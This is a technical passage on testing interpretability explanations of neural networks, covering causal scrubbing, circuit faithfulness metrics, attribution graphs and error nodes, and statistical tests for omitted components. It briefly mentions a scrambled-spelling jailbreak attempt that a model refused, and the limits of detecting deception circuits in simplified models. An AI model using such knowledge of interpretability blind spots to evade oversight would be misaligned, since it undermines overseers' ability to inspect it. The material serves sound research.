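The GPT-2 dictionaries that Dorrell tested could look sound on a test set that is mostly prose, because a few samples of code would hardly move the average. An average can hide any failure confined to a rare kind of input, as well as common errors that go in opposite directions. To find such failures, a researcher has to look at the residual separately for different groups of inputs.

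### Causal scrubbing and cancellation

Causal scrubbing, introduced in Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), tests a hypothesis about a network by swapping internal values that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is true. The researcher writes the hypothesis as a small graph of intermediate quantities and states which part of the network computes each one.

Suppose a network receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks whether the second does, and part D checks whether either condition holds. This permits two kinds of swap:

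- The researcher can replace A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both.
- The researcher can replace anything the hypothesis calls unimportant, such as the influence of the third number, with its value on a random input.

The algorithm works back from the output to the input, making a random swap that the hypothesis permits at every step. Like the shuffled plots in a lineup, the swapped values keep their usual distribution and lose only their connection to the particular input. The algorithm repeats this for many inputs and averages the loss. If the hypothesis is right, the average should be about the same as without the swaps. Researchers usually report the result as loss recovered, with the loss on shuffled labels as the baseline.

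A false hypothesis can still predict the average correctly. In an example from *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, the task is to add up a list of numbers whose last entry is always +1 or −1. The network returns the correct sum plus 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis says that the network ignores the last entry, which is false. Causal scrubbing therefore replaces that entry at random, with these results:

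| Real last entry | Substituted entry | Share of trials | Error without the swap | Error with the swap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The error is now 0 on 25% of trials, 2 on 50% and 4 on 25%, so its mean is still 2. Shuffled labels give a mean error of 6. Loss recovered is therefore $(6-2)/(6-2)$, or 100%, even though the hypothesis leaves out one of the network's inputs.

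Splitting the trials by the last entry exposes the fault. The mean error is 1 when the real entry is +1 and 3 when it is −1, whereas the network's own error is 2 in both cases. Splitting by any other entry would give a mean of 2 in every group, so the researcher has to choose the right variable. The mean squared error would also have exposed the fault, since it rises from 4 to 6, as would a direct comparison of outputs, which shows that the swaps change the network's answer by 2 on half of the trials.

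This kind of cancellation can happen only if the network makes mistakes. If the network's error were zero on every input, no swap could reduce it, so nothing could offset the error added by the bad swaps. The risk is therefore greatest on tasks the network does badly, as *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* warns.

*Causal Scrubbing* uses the average loss so that a hypothesis doesn't have to explain noise in the network's behaviour. It gives the example of a network that stores two features in one number and so makes errors when the features interfere. Scrubbing moves those errors to other inputs and leaves their average about the same. According to the paper, this is acceptable as long as the errors are unstructured, but the average loss can't show whether they are.

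### Faithfulness one prompt at a time

Averaging causes a further problem for circuits because each prompt's faithfulness is a ratio. Suppose the fully ablated network scores 0.5 on each of ten prompts. On nine of them, the full network scores 4.5 and the circuit scores 2.5, so faithfulness is $2/4 = 0.5$. On the tenth, the full network scores 0.6 and the circuit scores 1.6, so faithfulness is $1.1/0.1 = 11$. The mean faithfulness is 1.55, although the circuit recovers only half of the behaviour on nine of the ten prompts. The tenth prompt has the most extreme ratio but the smallest gap between circuit and network, 1 point instead of 2. Dividing the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators gives 0.53.

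Researchers found a similar pattern in 2025 when they re-examined how Gemma-2 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They used prompts like "The girls that the assistants hate", which need a plural verb next. Following a published method, they built a circuit of about 1,000 nodes, mostly SAE features, with a mean faithfulness of 0.833. But many individual prompts scored far below 0 or far above 1. On most of these prompts, the network's outputs for the two verb forms were nearly equal, so the score's denominator was close to zero.

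The researchers then kept only the prompts on which the network preferred the correct form by more than 4 points, which left 16,433 of 50,538. Mean faithfulness fell to 0.526. The scores formed two clusters. The circuit worked well on about half of these prompts and failed almost completely on the rest, so 0.526 doesn't describe a typical prompt any better than 0.833 did.

The size of the fall is hard to interpret. Dropping two thirds of the prompts removed the unstable ratios, but it also changed the kind of prompt tested, and the circuit may do worse when the network is confident. The researchers also chose the nodes with a faster approximation than the original work used, so their figures aren't a direct test of the original circuit.

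*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that this spread between prompts is mostly harmless. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the worst ratios again came from prompts with tiny denominators, and the raw gap between circuit and network was usually smaller on those prompts. The ratio for a single prompt can also fluctuate widely as the circuit grows. One prompt's faithfulness was within 0.27 of a perfect score with 31 connections, but off by about 80 with a larger circuit. Small denominators account for the outliers in the Gemma experiment but not for the two clusters, which appeared after the researchers had removed such denominators.

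A researcher should begin by plotting the residual for every input in raw units, such as the difference in score or the KL divergence. Two clusters or a long tail are a reason to look for a variable that separates the inputs with small residuals from those with large ones.

### Splits chosen in advance

The safest splits are those the researcher writes down before seeing the residuals. For a language model, the obvious candidates are the position of the relevant token, the topic, the language, the wording of the prompt, the model's confidence, and whether its answer is correct.

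Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested that last split on the task of working out whether Mary or John receives the gift. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 such prompts. They measured how often a circuit picks the same name as the network, for a published circuit found by hand and for circuits found by three automated methods. These are the results when everything outside the circuit has its average value:

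| Circuit | Faithfulness | Agreement where the network is right | Agreement where the network is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by hand | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Over all prompts, the hand-found circuit agrees with the network 98.8% of the time. A program that always gave the right name would agree 99.1% of the time, without explaining anything about the network. The automated methods selected circuits to match the network's full output distribution, including its mistakes, but those circuits still failed to reproduce most of the mistakes.

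On a set of multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of Gemma-2 2B's connections agreed with 80% of the model's correct answers but only 54% of its wrong ones. This gap is hard to attribute to mistakes being too rare to influence which parts the method selected, because the model was wrong on 38% of the examples used to find the circuit.

Confidence explains some of the gap. A network often prefers its wrong answers by only a small margin, and a small disturbance can reverse such a preference whether or not the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared wrong answers with correct answers that had equally small margins. For a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, agreement was 80% on all correct answers, 55% on wrong answers, and 47% on correct answers with matching margins, so that circuit is poor at small-margin answers in general. For GPT-2 on the task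 with two names, the gap remained after matching for every circuit in the table, so those circuits miss something specific to the mistakes.

A small gap is not always a good sign either. For the circuit found by hand in another task, changing the ablation method reduced the gap from 41 percentage points to 8, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell from 77% to 47%. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting both figures.

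A circuit's faithfulness can also depend on the position of the object being asked about. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of objects in boxes and asked what one of the boxes contained. The circuit they found using questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

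They made the same comparison for 136 pairs of task variants in three models, testing each variant's circuit on the other variant. They resampled the test prompts to estimate how much a score varies by chance, and counted a shortfall as a failure only if it was larger than that. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one in 86, and neither in 7.

A single circuit can hide such differences by including the parts for several mechanisms. On Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit for the box questions scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit found on an equal mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. However, 70% of its connections belonged to only one of the two single-task circuits, so its high scores do not show that the tasks share a mechanism.

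Wording can have a similar effect. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that, in GPT-2 small, sentence templates for verb agreement fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. The paper concludes that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase a task in countless ways. A more modest conclusion is that researchers who make a claim about a circuit should name the templates they tested it on.

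### Searching for bad subgroups

The researcher may not think of the right variable in advance. Searching over many variables can help, but it also creates false alarms. Suppose there are four variables with five levels each, which makes 20 groups. If the explanation is equally good everywhere and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 tests at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Combining the levels of two variables, such as "French" and "first position", adds 150 groups. The expected number of false alarms among all 170 groups is 8.5.

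The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 170 tests, the threshold is about 0.0003. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, even if the groups overlap. But a small group will seldom pass it, even when the explanation does fail there.

A better approach for a broad search is to divide the data in half:

1. On the first half, search freely for groups with large residuals, for example with a small decision tree that predicts the residual from the variables.
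2. Write down the few worst groups and the size of misfit that would matter.
3. Test only those groups on the second half, and correct for their number. With three groups, the threshold is 0.017.
4. Report the size of the misfit from the second half.

The last step matters because the worst of many groups in the first half probably looks worse than it is. Prompts from the same template or document should also stay in the same half, or the second half will partly repeat chance patterns from the first.

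Researchers who can't spare half of their data can repeatedly shuffle the residuals among the prompts, rerun the whole search, and record the worst group. The worst group in the real data should be clearly worse than these. Shah and Bühlmann's test made a similar comparison, using the best result over 100 penalties.

Rare groups need deliberate sampling. A random thousand of the Mary and John prompts would contain about nine that GPT-2 gets wrong, too few to split into smaller groups. Zhang and colleagues scored the circuits on all 884 prompts that GPT-2 got wrong and a random 10,000 of those it got right, then weighted the results to represent the full set.

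After finding that the hand-found circuit missed most of the network's mistakes, they searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head (one of the units that make up an attention layer) at a particular position. They chose 63 and tested the enlarged circuit on 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the network got wrong. The circuit's agreement with the network rose from 14% to 75% on the mistakes and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on the correct answers. On the mistakes, random additions with the same structure reached only 17 to 41% agreement, and biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name reached 20%. Most of the missed mistakes therefore came from identifiable parts that the circuit had left out.

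### Cases with undue influence

A split by input can also miss a single case that has distorted the whole explanation, as in Anscombe's sets III and IV. Regression analysts look for such cases with Cook's distance, which measures how much all of the predictions change when the analyst deletes one case and refits the equation:

$$D_i = \frac{\sum_j \big(\hat y_j - \hat y_{j(i)}\big)^2}{k\,s^2} = \frac{e_i^2}{k\,s^2}\cdot\frac{\ell_i}{(1-\ell_i)^2}$$

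Here $\hat y_{j(i)}$ is the prediction for case $j$ without case $i$, $k$ is the number of coefficients, and $s^2$ is the estimated noise variance. The leverage $\ell_i$ ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly a case pulls the equation towards itself, which depends on how unusual its input is. A case therefore has a large Cook's distance if it has both a sizeable residual and an unusual input. Analysts often investigate values above 1.

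In set III, the outlier at $x = 13$ has a Cook's distance of 1.39, and the next largest value is 0.30. In set IV, the analyst can't estimate a slope without the isolated point. That point therefore has a leverage of 1 and a residual of zero, and the second form of the expression becomes 0/0.

Circuits have no such shortcut formula, so the researcher has to delete prompts and repeat the calculation. In the ten-prompt example above, deleting the extreme prompt lowers mean faithfulness from 1.55 to 0.50. Deleting whole templates is also useful, because removing one of several near-identical prompts changes little even when the group determines the result.

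The choice of prompts can affect which parts the circuit includes, as well as its score. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that small edits to the data can produce an entirely different circuit, even when they replace examples with others that mean the same thing. The paper's method repeats the search on random subsets of the data and leaves out unstable parts. The parts it certifies provably stay the same under any edit to the data up to a given size.

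### Worst cases

For some uses, the researcher needs to know how badly an explanation can fail on any input. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, examined this for three published circuits in small models. One was the hand-found circuit for Mary and John. Another names the next parameter in the documentation of a Python function, and the third completes a phrase like "lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. They replaced everything outside each circuit with its values from another input and measured the KL divergence from the full network. These are the results for a million pairs of inputs that differed only in the details relevant to the task, such as the names:

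| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient's name | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Python parameter | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The circuit for years matches the network reasonably well even on its worst inputs. The other two circuits fail badly on inputs that look ordinary. In one prompt, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives away a necklace. The network predicts that Stephen receives it, while the circuit predicts Jacob with high confidence.

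Grouping the errors by the object in the prompt showed that the name circuit's largest errors were especially common with "kiss" and "necklace", although the circuit also did badly with some other objects and places. The published account of this circuit gives the object no role. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. That is a guess based on a dataset with only eight objects, but later work by Zhang and colleagues supports the broader point that the object matters. Their enlarged circuit reproduced 137 more of the network's mistakes than the original did. In 107 of those cases, replacing the information it had taken from the object with information from the word "snack" restored the correct name.

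When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the place and object differ between the paired inputs, the name circuit's mean KL divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15. They consider this test fair because the task requires neither detail. But it also gives the later layers a mixture of two different sentences, which may account for some of the increase.

Sampling can put an upper bound on how common bad cases are. The largest value among 299 independent samples has a 95% chance of exceeding the true 99th percentile, because $0.99^{299}$ is about 0.05, but this bound on the percentile is often very loose. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 samples allow a tighter bound with the same confidence, using the value 99.5% of the way up the sorted list. Neither bound covers the remaining 1% of inputs. If a failure occurs on one input in a million, a million independent samples will miss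 it 37% of the time.

A proof can cover every input in a region. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) join a network and its circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use verification software to prove that the two outputs never differ by more than a chosen amount within a small distance of given inputs. Their circuits were much more robust than those from standard methods, which could stop matching the network after tiny changes to the input. The experiments used image models, where a small change to an input has a natural definition. The guarantee doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen regions.

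### Inputs unlike the test data

Even a thorough search of the test data will miss failures on kinds of input the data doesn't contain. This matters when researchers study a simplified copy of a network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) asks whether finding no "deception circuits" in such a copy would justify calling the original safe. The answer depends partly on whether the copy still matches the original in situations where deception might occur.

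In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested how well a simplified model's predictions match the original's on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types, with at most 10 levels of nesting. They then simplified the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the second attention layer reads from. When they kept only four dimensions of these vectors, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network often gave different answers.

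Splitting the errors by nesting depth showed that a simplified version with eight dimensions made similar errors to the original at shallow depths, but failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplification keeps coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but loses finer detail that the network needs for unfamiliar inputs. They chose the dimensions by how much the vectors varied on training data, so the simplification could easily drop an important direction with little variation.

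Another simplification, which didn't depend on data, made the layer read only from its highest-scoring token. It matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. Someone who relied on this simplification would expect the network to succeed on some inputs where it fails.

The researchers also trained networks on Java code and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. Simplified versions matched the original less well on the new languages. The gap was small when the network was predicting spaces and keywords, and larger when it was predicting closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier. Simplifying one attention head that seems to copy earlier names reduced agreement on those names to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages. An average over all characters would have mostly hidden this drop, because predictions of other characters hardly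 depend on that head.

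## Testing whether the residual affects what the network does

A residual can follow a clear pattern without affecting what the network does next. To test whether it has an effect, researchers remove the residual or put it back and see what changes. Inserting an SAE and measuring the KL divergence is a crude version of this test. SAE errors in GPT-2 seemed unusually damaging, but this effect mostly disappeared once the baseline matched the activations. An average KL divergence also doesn't show which computations relied on the residual.

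The size of a residual is a poor guide to its effect. Let $m$ be a score calculated from the network's output, and let $g$ be its gradient with respect to an activation, meaning how fast the score changes with each coordinate. Removing a small residual $e$ from the activation changes the score by about $-g^\top e$. Suppose $g = (5, 0)$. Removing a residual of $(0.1, 0)$ lowers the score by 0.5, while removing $(0, 3)$, which is 30 times as long, leaves the score unchanged. Thresholds can make small residuals matter even more. If a later neuron switches on at 1 and its input is 1.05, removing a residual that contributes 0.1 to that input switches the neuron off, which can change whatever depends on it.

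There is evidence that large residuals can have little effect on a network's output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and set the others to zero. This worked badly on its own, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1. When they passed the remaining output through a trained linear map, the KL divergence from the original network fell below that of transcoders, even though the FVU was still much higher than the transcoders'. Adding further trained terms lowered FVU without improving the KL divergence.

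They conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained to minimize KL divergence as well as reconstruction error, while transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction error alone. But the map can use only information from the kept neurons, so much of the MLP output it failed to reconstruct must have had little influence on the predictions.

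### Attribution graphs and error nodes

To see where a residual enters a computation, researchers can use the graphs of features mentioned at the start, called attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the current form of these graphs on an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The reconstructed MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

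$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and the matrix $W^{\ell'\to\ell}$ holds the directions they write at layer $\ell$. For a given prompt, the researchers build the graph as follows:

1. They run the network and record its attention patterns (how strongly each position reads from each earlier one) and the scaling factors of its normalization steps. They then hold these fixed.
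2. They replace each MLP's output with the reconstruction $\hat y^\ell$ and add back the error $y^\ell - \hat y^\ell$ as a constant.
3. For each pair of nodes, they calculate an edge weight, which is the source's activation times the strength of its connection to the target. Since everything else is fixed, the total input to a feature is just the sum of the edges into it.
4. They work backwards from the predicted token and discard the nodes and edges with little influence on it.

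One of their prompts introduces the made-up "National Digital Analytics Group" and starts its acronym with "N", which the model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed into features for their initial letters, which then feed into features that promote "DAG".

An error node has outgoing edges because later features take the residual stream as input, and the error is part of it. It has no incoming edges because the researchers obtained the error by subtraction and no feature computes it. When someone traces the cause of a prediction back to an error node, the trace stops there, even though the MLP in the real network computed the same vector from its input.

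The most direct way to test how much the errors matter is to leave them all out. When Ameisen and colleagues did this with their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the most probable next token matched the original network's on 50% of test prompts. The average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, but errors at one layer change the inputs to the next, so the errors accumulate.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* repeats the 50% figure without saying how the prompts were chosen. Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the model's prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%. This excluded easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text may well be higher. It also excluded all the network's mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues found that circuits are especially bad at reproducing mistakes.

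### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues summarize the role of error nodes with two scores. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the total strength of all paths from it to the output. If $P$ is the matrix of rescaled edges, adding up paths of every length gives

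$$P + P^2 + P^3 + \cdots = (I-P)^{-1} - I$$

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes the replacement score as the fraction of end-to-end paths, weighted by strength, that run from the input to the output entirely through features. It describes the completeness score as the fraction of each node's incoming edges that come from features or input tokens instead of error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output.

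Consider a graph in which the output takes 0.6 of its input from feature A and 0.4 from an error node. Feature A takes 0.7 from the input token and 0.3 from another error node. There are three paths to the output:

| Path | Strength |
| --- | --- |
| Input token → A → output | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Error node → A → output | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Error node → output | 0.40 |

Only the path from the input token avoids the error nodes, so the replacement score is 0.42. For completeness, 60% of the output's incoming edges come from features, as do 70% of A's if we count the input token. The output has a weight of 1 and A has a weight of 0.6, so the score is

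$$\frac{1 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.7}{1 + 0.6} \approx 0.64$$

Completeness partly counts a path that error nodes interrupt, whereas replacement doesn't count it at all. In a chain of five steps where each node takes 90% of its input from the previous feature and 10% from an error node, completeness is 0.9 but replacement is $0.9^5$, or about 0.59.

This helps to explain the scores that Ameisen and colleagues list for two types of transcoder with ten million features each:

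| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-layer transcoders | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |
| One transcoder per layer | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders account for nearly the same share of each node's input, which is called completeness. Raising completeness to the power of the path length gives 0.60 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.40 for per-layer ones, close to their actual replacement scores. So most of the gap in replacement scores seems to come from cross-layer transcoders having shorter paths rather than explaining each step better.

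Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not be the ones the network uses. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduces them all to features in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues also see Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other in the per-layer graph, an interaction the cross-layer graph can't show. If the network really works that way, the cross-layer graph is less accurate than the per-layer graph, despite its higher replacement score.

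The scores have other weaknesses as measures of what a residual does. Suppose a feature contributes +3 to the output and two error nodes contribute +1 and −1. The errors cancel, but they count as 40% of the output's input because the calculation uses absolute values. Shabalin and Piotrowski also note that a graph with every neuron as a node has a replacement score of 1.0. Such a graph has no error nodes, but it leaves the meaning of every neuron unexplained.

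Their experiments show that graph scores and KL divergence can rank explanations differently. With 10 to 100 active features, the Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, but the neurons with the trained linear map did better than the transcoders on KL divergence.

### What later graphs achieve

Some later graphs have much better scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Its transcoders explain only 70 to 80% of the variance, apparently less than the 18-layer model's transcoders do. The models and prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but better graph scores evidently don't require a smaller reconstruction error.

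In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a transcoder for the larger Qwen3-8B allocate a fixed number of active features among the layers. Compared with giving every layer the same number, this lowered average FVU only from 27.6% to 27.1%, but improved both graph scores. With equal numbers of features, FVU was above 40% in layers 15 to 19 and below 4% in the last layer. A researcher tracing a computation through the middle layers would therefore face much more unexplained variance than the average suggests.

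The scores also depend on how long the prompt is and which nodes count as explained. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, both scores rose as conversations grew from two turns to six, for unknown reasons. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes how Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, calculates the scores for the smaller graphs that users assemble. It treats only the features that the user has put into groups as explained.

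Pruning also lowers a graph's completeness score, because Ameisen and colleagues count the discarded nodes as errors. For one acronym prompt, completeness was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes that their default setting keeps, and 0.58 with 27. The score of a full graph therefore overstates how much of the computation readers see in the pruned version.

Some gaps in the explanation don't appear as error nodes. The graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between positions but not why the network moved it. In one example, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", and Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the reason attention went there, which is probably that the word before it was also "Aunt". This omission doesn't lower either score. A later article in the Transformer Circuits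 Thread, the online journal that published the original work, adds a method for breaking down attention computations.

### A refusal with no visible cause

Error nodes are most troublesome when they hide the part of a computation that a researcher wants to understand. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for an Office macro that searches for passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. The model refuses. In the attribution graph, features related to refusal are active just before the answer, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal back to anything in the request.

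They suggest that the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. If so, the residual is large on the inputs people write to get around a model's safeguards, and a good average score on ordinary text doesn't show that the transcoder works well on them. But this is only one example, and nobody has reported how often it happens.

The two scores can differ widely in a case like this. Suppose 95% of the output's input comes from a refusal feature, and 95% of that feature's input comes from error nodes. Completeness is about 0.51, mostly because the last step is well explained, but the replacement score is below 0.05. A researcher could confirm that suppressing the refusal feature prevents the refusal and still not know whether the model refused because of the request for malware or because of the strange spelling.

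Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) also warn that a graph may miss important mechanisms when much of the influence in it starts at error nodes. Their open-source tool, *circuit-tracer*, builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Disturbing the graph and the network

Researchers can also use an attribution graph to predict what would happen if a feature were stronger or weaker. Ameisen and colleagues tested these predictions by making the same change in the replacement model, with its errors added back, and in the original network. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. They agreed less in later layers, especially in size.

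With a cosine similarity of 0.8, the predicted effect would still miss $1 - 0.8^2$, or 36%, of the squared length of the real effect, even if it were rescaled to the ideal length. This was among the better results, since the appendix gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 at one layer for different layers and kinds of change.

The error nodes probably account for some of the mismatch. The replacement model keeps them at their original values, but in the network, changing an MLP's input can also change the part of its output that the transcoder misses. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixing the normalization factors also distorts the size of the effects. Larger dictionaries didn't help. The graphs scored higher with them but predicted the direction of the effects slightly less accurately, so a better score on the original prompt doesn't guarantee better predictions of interventions.

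In another test, they ablated features one at a time in the network and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph assigned to each pair. The rank correlation was 0.72 over 20 prompts. Some of this agreement may result from the test's design. With attention held fixed, the same weights determine both the direct edge between two features and the effect it predicts, so the two are almost certain to match. Predictions about indirect effects are more informative, such as how ablating feature A changes feature C when A drives B and B drives C.

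### Removing the errors and restoring later features

The researchers who re-examined verb agreement in Gemma-2 2B in 2025 tried to find out what the errors in their circuit did. The circuit used separate SAEs for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention layers and MLPs, with an error node for each. Ablating the errors of the residual-stream SAEs did far more damage than ablating the others, so they focused on those errors at the last word of prompts such as "The girls that the assistants hate".

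In the published diagram of the circuit, these error nodes mostly connected to one another through the early and middle layers. The researchers wondered whether the network was building up a later feature, such as the one for plural subjects at layer 18, over several layers. An SAE trained on a single layer might not capture the partly built feature and would leave it in the residual. Each error would then be an intermediate stage of a feature that an SAE at a later layer does capture.

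This idea makes a clear prediction. If the errors serve only to compute the plural-subject feature, then ablating them should ruin the prediction, and setting that one feature back to its normal value should repair it completely. The researchers replaced the errors with their averages at every layer except the last two, and then restored features at later layers:

| Intervention | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- |
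| None | 1 |
| Errors replaced with their averages | 0.13 |
| The same, with about 25 features restored in layers 18 and 19 | roughly 0.75 to 0.85 |

The large drop shows that the network depends on something in the errors, or at least that removing them disrupts it. The recovery was only partial and took about 25 features instead of one, which counts against the original hypothesis. A broader version is still possible, in which the errors help to compute a whole set of features in those two layers.

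The result also makes it somewhat less likely that the errors influence the answer mainly by a route that bypasses the SAE features. But it doesn't exclude such a route, which could account for the missing 15 to 25%. The restored features may also simply carry the answer, in which case restoring them at layer 18 would improve the score even if the errors had originally delivered the answer another way.

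Several other explanations remain:

- The errors may contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn at one layer after another. The researchers thought this odd, because verb agreement is so common in text.
- They may contain near-duplicates of known features, perhaps left over from earlier in training. But removing a mere duplicate should probably have done less damage.
- Ablating the errors may give later layers an input so unusual that they malfunction, whatever the errors contained.

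One observation counts against the last of these. Patching in error nodes from a prompt with the other verb form made the model favour that form, so the errors contain information specific to the prompt. However, both explanations could be partly true. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error separately. Doing so would show whether the part that Engels and colleagues thought more feature-like causes most of the effect.

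When the researchers replaced the errors with zeros instead of averages, restoring 100 features brought faithfulness back to 1. They had expected zeros to be more disruptive, and the result is hard to explain. Until someone explains it, the best guess is that the exact percentages depend as much on the method of ablation as on the errors.

### Testing the parts that a circuit leaves out

When someone claims that a circuit is complete, they imply that the parts outside it don't matter. Checking this one part at a time is often impractical. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and patching each of them requires another run of the network. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients. For a part with value $n$ on the original prompt and $n'$ on another prompt, the estimated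 change in the loss $L$ is

$$\hat I(n) = (n' - n)^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

This is a linear approximation, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two ways it misses important parts. If an attention weight is already close to 0 or 1, its gradient is nearly zero, even though a large change to its input could change the weight a lot. And if a part has opposite effects through different routes, small errors in the estimates can make its total effect look close to zero. They corrected for both problems, but parts with large effects could still go unnoticed.

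They therefore added a test of the parts that remain after setting aside those with the highest estimates. The researcher patches random subsets of the remaining parts and records the change in loss each time. To estimate a part's own effect, the researcher takes the average change for subsets that contain it and subtracts the average for subsets that don't. This relies on the effects of the parts roughly adding up.

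The test reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that a part has an effect of at least $\theta$ unless there is enough evidence against it. This is similar to the earlier requirement that a whole interval lie below a limit. Suppose the averages differ by 0.04, with a standard error of 0.02. For $\theta = 0.10$, the test statistic is $(0.10 - 0.04)/0.02 = 3$, so an effect that large can be ruled out with a p-value of about 0.001. For $\theta = 0.05$, the statistic is only 0.5, so an effect of that size can't be ruled out.

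The researcher reports the smallest $\theta$ that can be ruled out for every part in the remainder. This needs no Bonferroni correction, because the claim can be made only if every part passes. In Pythia-12B, with the 1,024 highest-ranked parts set aside, one example had a large missed effect, and the bound settled near the largest such effect fairly early. In an example without a large missed effect, the bound kept shrinking as the number of samples grew.

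Even when the bound on each omitted part is small, their combined effect can be large. If patching any one of 10,000 omitted parts raises the loss by 0.0005, patching them all raises it by 5, provided the effects add up. A researcher should therefore also patch the whole remainder at once, as an ordinary faithfulness test does. The bound also covers only the average effect over prompts. Kramár and colleagues found a few parts that mattered only for a particular name, and averaging over many names makes such parts look unimportant.

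Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, propose three formal tests for a circuit:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full network should outscore each other about equally often. The test allows some tolerance, such as 40 to 60% of prompts.
- **Independence.** The researcher ablates the circuit and runs the rest of the network. The scores of what is left should be statistically independent of the full network's scores. If they still rise and fall together, the omitted parts have kept some relevant information.
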